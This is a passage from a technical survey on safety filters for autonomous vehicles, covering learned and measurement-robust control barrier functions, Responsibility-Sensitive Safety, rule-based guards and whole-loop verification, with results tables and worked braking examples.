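Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues address actuator limits directly in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026). They simulated a small racing car whose tyres lose grip in hard turns and whose steering takes time to move. Its motion isn't linear in the command, so the usual CBF condition isn't either. An integral CBF avoids this problem by treating the current command as part of the state. The layer then chooses how fast to change the command, and the condition is linear in that rate.

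Three networks provide the car model, basic controller and barrier that an engineer would normally have to write down. To train the barrier, Vamsi and colleagues labelled a state safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated for 1.5 seconds with the learned model, would avoid a collision. This extends the idea of stopping distance to swerving. Of the states outside an obstacle, this labelling marked 0.34% as unsafe at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% at speeds above 4 m/s. A barrier trained only on the obstacle's shape would have treated all of these as safe.

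The layer solves a QP in which the limits on each actuator's range and speed of movement are hard, while the barrier constraints have slack. Its properties differ greatly in strength:

- The actuator limits hold exactly. For the range limits, this also requires that the gain used near a limit is not too high for the length of the time step.
- If the current command is within its range, the QP always has a solution. Vamsi and colleagues prove this, and the solver found one at all 74,590 steps they recorded, as the slack ensures.
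- Avoiding obstacles and walls is only approximate. The barrier and the car model are learned, and the slack allows violations.

A theorem bounds how far the learned networks can shift the command in one step. It covers a simplified version of the program with one barrier and no slack, and Vamsi and colleagues do not claim that its explicit bound holds for the version they ran.

They raced the car on 200 cluttered track layouts that they hadn't used for tuning. The comparison included a planner that tries 50 random command sequences at each step, both alone and with filters. One of the filters was a conventional higher-order CBF that used a simpler vehicle model. A run counts as unsafe if the car collided or left the track. These are the results at 4 m/s:

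| Method | Finished | Unsafe | Stalled | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Planner with conventional CBF filter | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |
| Learned controller with learned filter | 155 | 1 | 44 | 0 |
| Planner with learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

With the learned filter, the planner had no unsafe runs, but it finished only one more race than before and stalled 11 more times. Stopping in front of an obstacle is fine on an empty track but much less acceptable on a motorway. Even with no unsafe runs in 200, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%. The conventional filter's poor result mainly shows the risk of using the wrong vehicle model, since its barrier described a car that doesn't slide.

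A second benchmark compared Vamsi and colleagues' filter, which imposes hard actuator limits, with SABLAS, which learns its filter and controller together and enforces the limits through a penalty. The hard-limit filter respected the limits in every run, while SABLAS did so in 53%. But SABLAS reached the goal in 89% of runs, compared with 71% for the hard-limit filter.

The learned filter failed at higher speed. At 6 m/s the racing car's front tyres reached the limit of their grip, where turning the wheel further no longer produces more sideways force. The learned barrier then gave the wrong sign for the effect of steering, and the filter steered the car into the wall even though the QP still had a solution and the actuators stayed within their limits. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that a finer barrier would not fix this and that the filter would have to plan several steps ahead.

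## Errors in the estimated scene and in the vehicle model

A CBF keeps a car in its safe set only if the layer computes the constraint from the true state and a correct model of the car. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its barrier is h = d − v²/16, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, and its gain is 1 per second. Suppose the true gap is 25 metres but the camera software reports 30. The layer computes h = 5 and permits any braking of 6 m/s² or more, but at the true gap h is 0 and the car needs the full 8 m/s².

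When the car brakes at 6 m/s², the true margin shrinks at 5 m/s, so the car leaves its safe set immediately. Even if the software corrected its estimate after a tenth of a second and the car then braked fully, it would still hit the lorry at nearly 3 m/s. If the estimate stays 5 metres too long and the car brakes only as hard as the layer requires, it hits the lorry at about 8 m/s. The computed h stays positive throughout, so the car's log would contain no violation.

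An error in the vehicle model can cause a similar collision. Suppose the reported gap of 30 metres is correct, but the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 6 m/s². The layer again starts by requiring 6 m/s² and then requires more, which the tyres can't supply. The car needs 33 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 6 m/s.

### Driving from a camera image

*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2022) measured how much estimation errors matter in a network that drives from a front camera. The network ends in BarrierNet, the layer with trainable gains. From each image, the network estimates the car's sideways distance from the lane centre, its heading, the distance along the road to an obstacle, and the obstacle's distance from the lane centre. BarrierNet uses these estimates to keep the car outside a disc that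 covers the obstacle.

The researchers trained and tested the network in VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recordings of real drives. They had about two hours of recordings from different seasons, weather and times of day. In the simulator they added a second car to the road, and a conventional controller with exact knowledge of both cars' positions drove past it. This produced a training set of about 400,000 images, along with the controller's commands and the true positions. The network then drove by itself in the simulator:

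| Network | Crash rate | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Without the barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| With the barrier layer | 28% | 0.55 m |
| With the barrier layer and true obstacle information | 3% | 0.61 m |

Adding the layer roughly halved the crash rate. The last two rows both include the layer but take its obstacle information from different sources, so the drop from 28% to 3% shows the effect of estimation errors. The paper's abstract describes its models as "safety guaranteed", but any such guarantee applies to the scene the network estimated.

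Xiao and colleagues also attribute most of the remaining crashes to wrong estimates from the camera. They suggest that the last 3% could be due to a mismatch between the barrier's vehicle model and the simulated car, or to the car's motion between time steps, but they did not test these explanations separately.

The crash rate rose with the size of the estimation errors, and most sharply with errors in the obstacle's sideways position. A large sideways error can put the estimated obstacle on the wrong side of the car. If a parked car is half a metre right of the lane centre and the network estimates that it is half a metre left, the barrier will favour steering right, into the parked car. The researchers caution that few of their samples had large errors.

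They also ran the system on a real Lexus at a rural test site, in snow. For safety, they mostly added virtual obstacles to the camera images and did very little testing with a real parked car. They show two obstacle trials that compare the system with and without the barrier. In one, both versions got past the obstacle, but the version with the barrier left more room. In the other, only the version with the barrier avoided the car. They give no crash rate for the Lexus.

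### Later results from images

Later networks did better in the same simulator. *ABNet* (2024) combines several BarrierNet layers and reports that the car passed every obstacle without crashing. But in Wong and colleagues' driving test, also in VISTA, ABNet crashed in most runs when it also had to stay in its lane. A perfect score on one set of simulated scenes is therefore weak evidence of how a network will do in others.

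Better perception may not be enough if the model of the car's motion is also learned. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, trained safety filters on DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes based on real ones. The filters only classified recorded commands as safe or unsafe, without driving a car. Those that used a learned barrier and a learned motion model caught at most 54% of the unsafe commands. Replacing the images with the true positions and velocities of all the vehicles didn't help; these filters then caught 50% and 53%.

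Yang and Sibai suspect that the fault lies in the motion models, which were trained on few accidents. In the learned constraints, the term containing the command was so small that whether the constraint held depended almost entirely on the state, so the filter could hardly correct a command. Another type of filter learned the boundary between safe and unsafe commands without a motion model. Working from images, it caught 71% to 92% of the unsafe commands but accepted only 27% to 60% of the safe ones. The labels were also rough, because the researchers marked commands as unsafe only from half a second before each collision.

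### A margin for measurement error

If the reported gap is never more than 5 metres too long, the obvious repair is to subtract 5 metres from it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this idea to errors in any part of the state. Let x̂ be the estimated state, u the command and ε the largest possible distance between x̂ and the true state. With a constant gain α, their condition is

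dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −αh,

with h and dh/dt computed at x̂. The rate dh/dt has one part that doesn't depend on the command and one part proportional to it. L₁ and L₃ are the fastest rates at which these two parts can change with the state, and L₂ is the same for αh. A command that meets this condition at the estimated state therefore meets the ordinary CBF condition at the true one.

If only the gap is uncertain, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is 1. With ε = 5 and a reported gap of 30 metres, the layer now requires the 8 m/s² that the car needed.

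The margin can be larger than necessary because it adds separate worst cases. Suppose the gap is exactly 30 metres and the speed reading of 20 m/s may be wrong by 1 m/s. For speeds up to 24 m/s, L₁ is 1, L₂ is 3 and L₃ is ⅛, and the layer again requires braking at 8 m/s². But braking at 7.1 m/s² would satisfy the ordinary condition at every speed from 19 to 21 m/s.

The guarantee depends on ε, which for a learned perception system has to come from data. Dean and colleagues assume that the error at a state x is at most

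Lγ + σ/√n(x),

where n(x) is the number of training examples within a distance γ of x, and L and σ are constants. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second term. With no examples nearby, the second term is infinite, so the formula gives no bound outside the training data. Even within the data, it is a simplified model of learning. The paper connects it to a theorem that holds with high probability for one class of regression methods, and notes that machine learning research usually studies average errors, not the error at each point.

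Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary CBF filter but stayed inside when the margin was added. The filter allowed for an error of at most 0.2, but the largest error in that run was 0.201. The excess did no harm, but it shows that an assumed bound can fail even when the training images densely cover the range of states.

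### Errors without a usable bound

The theory also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely. This fails when a van blocks a camera's view, because the image can be the same whether or not a child is behind the van. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) lists occlusion, missed objects and misclassified objects among the faults of AI-based perception, and notes that methods for choosing driving manoeuvres usually assume perfect perception. If the software misses the lorry, the layer has no gap to subtract a margin from.

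Where a numerical bound on the error makes sense, it can vary with the situation. A single bound has to cover the worst case, so it is too cautious where perception works well. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that errors often depend more on the state than on the time since the start of a run. Conformal prediction sets a bound from errors on held-out examples, for instance one that covers 95% of them. That rate applies to new cases only if they resemble the held-out ones. Even then, at ten estimates per second, a 95% bound on each estimate would fail about once every two seconds on average.

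*VISION-SLS* (2026) uses a learned bound of this kind to plan a simulated car's route from overhead images. The researchers covered part of the scene with a nearly opaque patch, which made the bound larger there. The planner avoided the patch, while a planner that ignored the uncertainty drove through it. They checked the bound at 500 randomly chosen states, which tests typical errors reasonably well but can miss rare large ones.

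Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest case. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes Dean and colleagues' margin as protection against fixed, bounded errors, and proposes a filter that adapts its margin when measurements differ from the training data. This helps only if the system recognises the unfamiliar input and makes the margin large enough.

### Learned margins

More recent work tries to reduce the caution that margins cause. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) starts from the case of a robot that can't tell whether an obstacle is slightly left or slightly right of its path. A filter that requires one command to be safe for every possible obstacle position may rule out steering either way, so the robot slows down or stops.

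The first filter, DMR-CBF, takes the worst case only for the part of the condition that doesn't involve the command. It computes the effect of the command from the estimated state, which lets it commit to a side but exposes it to the wrong-side error that was harmful in the driving experiment. After choosing a command, the program can check whether that command is safe for every state within the error bound. The guarantee holds only if this check succeeds at every step.

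The second filter, NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a network that outputs the margin. The network first learns to imitate DMR-CBF, then trains on simulated runs with penalties for collisions, changing the proposed command and using a large margin. This table shows results for a simulated drone flying past an obstacle, with 1,000 runs per setting. "Duality CBF" is an earlier filter that requires safety for every possible state, and "R-CBF-QP" is an earlier filter that adjusts a margin to the size of the error.

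| Filter | Unsafe, smaller errors (0.1) | Unsafe, larger errors (0.3) | Out of time, larger errors | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF-QP | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The learned margin was as safe as the calculated one in these tests and added little computing time. But both filters receive the error bound as an input, and Rober and colleagues state that the learned margin has no formal guarantee away from its training data. The tests also suited the learned filter, because each run had a constant error drawn from within the bound, as in its training, whereas a camera's errors can change suddenly between frames.

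They then had a four-legged robot walk past two obstacles ten times with each of two filters. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. It hit an obstacle in three runs with the ordinary CBF and in none with the learned margin. However, the researchers knew about both errors in advance and had set the error bound to cover them. Ten runs without a collision are also compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

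### Observers with an error bound

The error bound can also come from the observer, a program that estimates the state by combining a model's predictions with new measurements, including quantities that no sensor measures directly. In *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) train an observer and a model of the machine together. During training, they use the HardNet-Aff projection to enforce a condition under which two estimates that start apart but receive the same data move towards each other. They call an observer "safety-compatible" if its error has a bound that a controller with a suitable margin can use.

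Their theorem bounds the estimation error by the sum of four terms. The first comes from the error in the starting estimate and shrinks exponentially. Two are proportional to errors in the commands and measurements that the observer receives. The last is proportional to the square root of a weighted sum of the learned networks' worst errors, so halving this term requires cutting those errors to a quarter.

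The bound can be much larger than the errors seen in practice. For a simulated bicycle following a curved path, the chosen constants multiply the measurement error by 5, so a measurement error of 0.05 would allow an estimation error of 0.25 before adding the other terms. The test region extended only 0.8 to either side of the path. In a run with noise, the typical estimation error was about 0.06 after the first second.

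The last term requires the networks' worst error over a bounded region of states, but training data give the error only at sampled points. The theorem also assumes that the true and estimated states never leave that region. Bae and colleagues reported typical errors in simulation and did not connect the observer to a safety filter. Their bicycle's sensor supplied its sideways position directly, so a camera-based version would first need a bound on the camera's errors.

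### Commands that are safe for every model

For errors in the machine's model, a layer can accept only the commands that work for every model in a stated range. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, describe the machine by

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

The matrices are known, while w stands for disturbances and everything the model gets wrong. It can take any value within the bound. The aim is stability, meaning that the state returns to an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering in place. The layer uses a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and accepts a command only if

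dV/dt ≤ −αV for every permitted w.

If the bound on w doesn't depend on the command (D = 0), the accepted commands form a half-space, so the layer can use the projection formula for one linear constraint. The feasible set is never empty, because the calculation that produces P also produces a linear controller whose commands are always in it. But this argument doesn't account for limits on the commands, so a real actuator might not be able to carry out the controller's commands.

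In a simulated drone test, the robust linear controller had an average cost of 13.8. Two networks with the projection layer had costs of 11.0 and 8.3, while the same kinds of network without it had costs of 2.5 and 7.7. Under the most damaging disturbances the bound allowed, the linear controller's cost rose to 64.8. Costs rose to about 26 for the networks with the layer, and to 546 and 138 for those without it. The layer doesn't guarantee a low cost, though. In a test on a small power grid, the networks with the layer stayed stable under the worst disturbances, but their costs were about eight or nine times the linear controller's.

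For the drone, the bound on w covers the error from replacing the known nonlinear equations with linear ones, and it is valid only near the equilibrium. Donti and colleagues therefore choose starting states from which V can fall without the drone leaving that region. This is an advantage over the learned bounds above, because the controller keeps the drone where the bound applies. The method still requires an exact measurement of the state and a correct bound. A car maker would have to establish the bound from tests of tyres, loads and road surfaces, and tests on wet roads wouldn't cover ice.

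The same idea applies to the braking car. Suppose the car delivers between 75% and 100% of the braking the layer commands, so a command of 8 m/s² produces at least 6 m/s². The barrier must then use the longer stopping distance, h = d − v²/12. At 20 m/s and a gap of 40 metres, the layer requires a braking command of 5.3 m/s², compared with 2 m/s² under the original barrier. On a dry road, the car would brake much harder than necessary.

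### More caution and more empty feasible sets

Margins also shrink the feasible set, which can become empty while the car is still safe. With the original barrier and a gap error of up to 5 metres, a reported gap of 29 metres requires braking at 8.4 m/s². No permitted command achieves this, although the true gap may be as large as 34 metres. Full braking is an obvious fallback for the car, but a machine that has to choose between steering left and right may not have one.

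The designer has to allow for the error twice to ensure that a permitted command exists for every possible estimate. The estimate may be 5 metres too short, and the layer subtracts another 5. At 20 m/s, the car therefore needs a true gap of 35 metres instead of 25. Dean and colleagues find the same factor of two in their general condition for the largest tolerable error. If the error exceeds that limit, a barrier that works with perfect measurements may leave some states without a permitted command.

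In practice, they add a slack variable with a squared penalty. This partly defeats the purpose of the margin, because the slack is most likely to be needed when the estimate is poor or the obstacle is close.

Allowing for both the gap error and the weaker brakes raises the required gap to about 43 metres, or 2.2 seconds of travel at 20 m/s. That is close to the two-second gap drivers learn to keep, so these margins are practical. If the gap error could reach 15 metres, the car would need about 63 metres, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the space.

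## Whether the written constraints capture safe driving

Even with a perfect solver, exact measurements and a correct vehicle model, a constraint layer enforces only the limits that someone wrote down. Premise 4 is that these limits cover what makes the machine dangerous.

Engineers can check fairly easily whether a written constraint captures a physical limit. A rotor's thrust, a joint's torque and a tyre's grip depend on the machine and the surface it touches, so engineers can measure each one and write it as an inequality. Safety in traffic also depends on what other people do next. A gap of 20 metres is ample if the car ahead keeps going but may be too short if it brakes hard. A traffic rule therefore has to include an assumption about what the other driver will do.

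### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wrote down such assumptions for Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

1. Don't drive into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving sideways.
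3. Give way when necessary, even if you have priority.
4. Drive cautiously where something could be hidden from view.
5. Avoid every crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The formula for the first rule gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d_min = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond.

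- vᵣρ + ½aρ² is the distance the rear car covers before it responds, if it happens to be accelerating at its maximum rate a.
- (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at the modest rate b.
- v_f²/(2B) is the stopping distance of the front car, if it brakes at the hardest rate the model assumes, B.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². For two cars at 20 m/s, the terms are 6.1, 53.0 and 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 34 metres, or 1.7 seconds of travel. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

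| Change to the sample values | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 34 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 39 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 52 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 57 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 59 m |

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse.

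RSS treats other road users one at a time. On a simple road, each car ahead puts an upper limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. RSS deliberately doesn't require a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because that duty could contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead.

### Criticisms of the assumptions

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision during braking because it compares only the places where the cars stop. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear one responds in half a second without accelerating and then brakes at 8 m/s² while the front one brakes at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car stops sooner. But the rear car gains a metre on the front one before it slows to the front car's speed. The original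 proof isn't wrong, but it assumes that the front car has the higher braking rate, so it doesn't cover this case. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to cover it.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the true braking rates. The car ahead may have better tyres than usual, or one car may brake on cleared road while the other is on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), the rear car needs about 41 metres when it can brake at 0.6 g, and 695 metres when ice limits it to 0.05 g. A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave impractically large gaps on a dry road. They therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own limits and proof, though the car may still pick the wrong category.

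Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their proof no longer applies if a car brakes harder than the assumed limit B, and they want regulators to choose the values. Weast (2020) defends this approach on Intel's behalf in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. He argues that to rule out every rear-end collision, a car would have to assume that every vehicle ahead had a racing car's brakes, and would leave gaps large enough to disrupt traffic. That is a good reason to choose a moderate B, but it means the proof guarantees safety only when cars brake within a limit that regulators would choose partly to keep traffic moving.

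A wrong assumption does not always cause a crash. In the example with a 34-metre gap, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car brakes at only 4, it hits the front car at about 6 m/s in the worst case. Braking at 4.5 would avoid the collision, and most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road.

Covering every traffic scenario is a more lasting difficulty. Hasuo notes that each scenario needs its own rule and proof, and that the number of scenarios is huge. Hasuo still recommends using an incomplete set of rules in a safety filter, since it protects the car in the scenarios it covers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that RSS prevents collisions in a model of driving, and adds that the car must therefore detect when the real situation no longer matches the model.

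### Not causing a crash

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the car beside it swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example to show that absolute safety is impossible for any car on the road. There would be no crashes if everyone obeyed the rules, but an RSS car shares the road with people who don't.

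The difference affects how the car drives. In one of their examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible, so until then it can drive normally "without worrying about the pedestrian". A careful human driver might slow down anyway, for instance if the pedestrian were a child looking the other way.

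Critics objected that RSS seemed designed to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, answers that RSS also requires cars to avoid crashes that others cause, even if they must break a traffic law to do so, for example by crossing a solid line. Shashua also reports that Mobileye compared RSS with 37 types of crash, covering 99.4% of 6 million crashes in a US study, and found none where the way RSS assigned blame conflicted with common sense. This is useful evidence about blame, but it doesn't measure how many of those crashes an RSS car would have avoided.

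A recent crash illustrates how much can depend on judgement that is hard to write down. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo said the child stepped out from behind an SUV and suffered minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph.

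With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling just under 16 mph would have stopped. The right speed on such a street depends on how likely a child is to be behind a parked vehicle. RSS's fourth rule covers hidden pedestrians, but someone has to choose how fast to assume they might emerge. Koopman and colleagues point out that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would cause permanent gridlock, and suggest raising the assumed risk after warning signs such as a ball rolling into the road.

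### A safety guard with five rules

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested written rules on a trained driving network. The network, TransFuser v6, drives from camera, lidar and radar data, and its weights stay frozen. Its command consists of two numbers between −1 and 1: u, which is throttle minus brake, and s, which is steering. The guard applies five rules:

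- **Planned path:** caps u if an obstacle lies in a corridor around the path the network plans to follow, using a stopping distance based on RSS.
- **Speed limit:** caps u when the car is too fast.
- **Red light:** caps u so that the car stops before the line.
- **Pedestrians:** caps u if someone is in the car's path or about to enter it.
- **Steering:** narrows the range of s as speed rises, to limit sideways acceleration.

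The guard then projects the network's command onto the set that all five rules permit. The paper writes this as a quadratic program, but each rule limits only u or only s, so the permitted set is a rectangle and the projection clips u and s separately.

The main test used Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other unfamiliar ones. The driving score measures progress along the route, with a deduction for each infraction. The success rate is the share of routes completed without infractions.

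| Measure | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The success rate on unfamiliar scenes rose by 10.6 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a 15% relative gain. The abstract also reports a reduction in collisions of "up to 53%". That figure is for pedestrians, whom the car hit on 6.3% of routes without the guard and 3.0% with it. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and those with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. In one example, the network accelerated towards a painted wall as if it were open road. The guard's radar check reacts to any solid object, so the guard stopped the car.

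These are large improvements for such a simple addition, but there were few collisions. With three runs of each of 100 routes, the pedestrian figures would correspond to a fall from 19 collisions to 9. Differences in set-up could also account for some of the change, because the results without the guard came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves.

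The guard's main drawback was delay. The share of routes with an infraction for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of more familiar situations, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8% and the driving score from 94.5 to 89.

Nearly a fifth of the runs on unfamiliar scenes still failed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues trace the added timeouts to the guard's inability to plan, though they don't give a cause for every failure. When the network steers into the oncoming lane, the guard can stop the car but can't supply a better route. The guard also misses any hazard that the perception system misses.

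### Why the permitted set is never empty

The guard clips each cap on u to between −1 and 1, so full braking (u = −1) always satisfies all four of those rules. The steering range always includes straight ahead, so the command "brake fully and steer straight" is always allowed, and the guard needs neither slack variables nor a priority order like PoSafeNet's. The paper describes the oncoming-lane case as having no allowed command left, but its formulas still allow full braking and only rule out making progress.

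However, a non-empty set doesn't mean the car can avoid a collision. If the car is too close to an obstacle to stop, the cap stays at −1 and the car brakes fully until it hits the obstacle.

The caps can also be too high. For a red light at distance d, the guard computes the highest speed from which the car could stop, v_stop = √(2·a_brake·d), and sets the cap to (v_stop − v)/v_c, where v is the car's speed and v_c is a scaling constant. Suppose a_brake is 4 m/s² and the line is 50 metres away. Then v_stop is 20 m/s, so at 20 m/s the cap is zero and the car is allowed to coast, although it already needs to brake at 4 m/s² to stop in time. The guard subtracts a buffer from the true distance and assumes a cautious braking rate, which may compensate for this. But the paper doesn't prove that they always do, so its description of the corrections as "safe by construction" is too strong.

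Separate limits on u and s also don't account for the tyres' shared grip, so the rectangle includes commands the car may be unable to carry out.

### Leaving the lane to avoid a pedestrian

Swerving can sometimes avoid a collision that braking can't. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a country road when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The car travels 6 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to respond, and its tyres can deliver 8 m/s² of braking and sideways acceleration combined. If it brakes fully and stays in its lane, it hits the pedestrian at nearly 10 m/s. If it accelerates sideways at 6 m/s², it moves 2 metres across in 0.8 seconds, enough to clear the pedestrian, and has travelled about 22 metres by then. This calculation ignores the car's length and the time it takes to turn the wheels.

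A hard constraint to stay in the lane would rule out the swerve, and the car would hit the pedestrian while satisfying every constraint. Even if the car were free to cross the line, the lane-keeping limit of 3 m/s² would still lead to a collision, because the car would need about 29 metres of road to move 2 metres sideways. Both constraints are sensible in normal driving.

The guard has no rule against leaving the lane, but it can't make the car swerve. If the network proposes driving straight on, the guard leaves the steering command unchanged because it is within the permitted range. If the network proposes a swerve, the pedestrian rule may require full braking, which would use all the tyres' grip and leave none for steering. A rule that required the car to steer far enough left or right would split the permitted set into two pieces, like the one around the fallen branch, and some mechanism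 would have to choose between them.

RSS handles this case better because its fifth rule requires an evasive manoeuvre if one exists that respects the car's acceleration limits and its duties to everyone else. Mobileye gives the example of veering into the next lane when an object suddenly appears. The calculation assumes that the pedestrian will continue as before, so it can fail if they step back. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) extends the RSS proof to swerving. In their analysis, with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², allowing swerves shortens the safe following distance at speeds above 14.6 m/s. But the proof holds only if there is a free lane or shoulder and every vehicle follows the extended rules.

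Now suppose an empty parked car blocks the only way round the pedestrian. Shashua explains that RSS doesn't allow a car to avoid one crash by causing another, even if the second seems less serious, because the car might miss something, such as a baby in the back seat. The RSS car would therefore brake and hit the pedestrian at nearly 10 m/s, when most drivers would surely rather scrape the parked car. The RSS car wouldn't have caused the crash, but following the rule would still have led to the worse outcome. Shashua notes that RSS could permit such trades if society wanted them, in which case someone would have to specify which crashes a car may cause to avoid others.

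## Proving properties of the whole control loop

A constraint layer's guarantee assumes the state estimate and the vehicle model are correct, so a proof about the whole car also has to cover the camera, the estimator and the brakes.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers join proofs about separate parts by assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a guarantee, which is a property of its output that holds whenever its input meets a stated assumption. If every guarantee implies the next part's assumption, the whole chain has a guarantee too. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, divide a camera-driven machine into sensing, perception, control and dynamics. With a constraint layer as the controller, one step of the loop is

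o = camera(s, e), ŝ = estimator(o), u = layer(ŝ), s′ = F(s, u).

Here s is the true state, e stands for surroundings such as light and weather, o is the image, ŝ is the estimated state and u is the command. For the car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² and is approaching a stationary lorry, the chain could look like this:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light and weather are in the tested range, and nothing hides the lorry | The image shows the lorry clearly enough to estimate the gap | No proof |
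| Estimator | The image shows the lorry clearly | The estimated gap is within 5 metres of the true gap | Tests, no proof |
| Constraint layer | The estimated gap is within 5 metres of the true gap | The command meets the barrier condition for every gap in that range, or is full braking | Proof |
| Vehicle | The command is at most 8 m/s² | The car slows at the commanded rate | Tests, no proof |

If all four rows held, a car that can stop in time now could still stop in time at the next step, apart from small corrections for the time between updates. The mathematics for the third row is complete, but the other three rows describe the physical world.

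The chain is also circular, because the estimator's guarantee covers only situations like those in its tests, and the car stays in such situations only if its earlier commands were right. The engineer removes the circularity by induction over time, proving that a set R of safe states, which includes the starting state, is forward invariant, meaning that a car in R stays in R. The proof requires each guarantee to hold throughout R, including the rare states near its edge.

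One component's guarantee can be true without satisfying the assumption that another component relies on. If a constraint layer assumes that the brakes deliver 100% of the commanded deceleration, but worn brakes deliver only 75%, the layer gives no guarantee for that car, even though nothing is wrong with either part's own proof or tests.

The layer is the easiest part to fit into the chain. Findeisen and colleagues designed the layer on their drone so that every intermediate result is feasible, so the guarantee holds no matter when the computation stops. They also give a computable bound on how far the result lies from the exact projection. A typical version of the network and layer uses about 36 KiB of program memory on a small microcontroller.

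### Over-approximating the reachable set

The reachable set contains all the states a system can get to from given starting states. If this set doesn't overlap the dangerous states, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers. Computing the set exactly is usually impractical for a loop that contains a neural network, so verification tools compute a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set doesn't overlap the dangerous states either, the system is safe for that period. If it does, the result is inconclusive.

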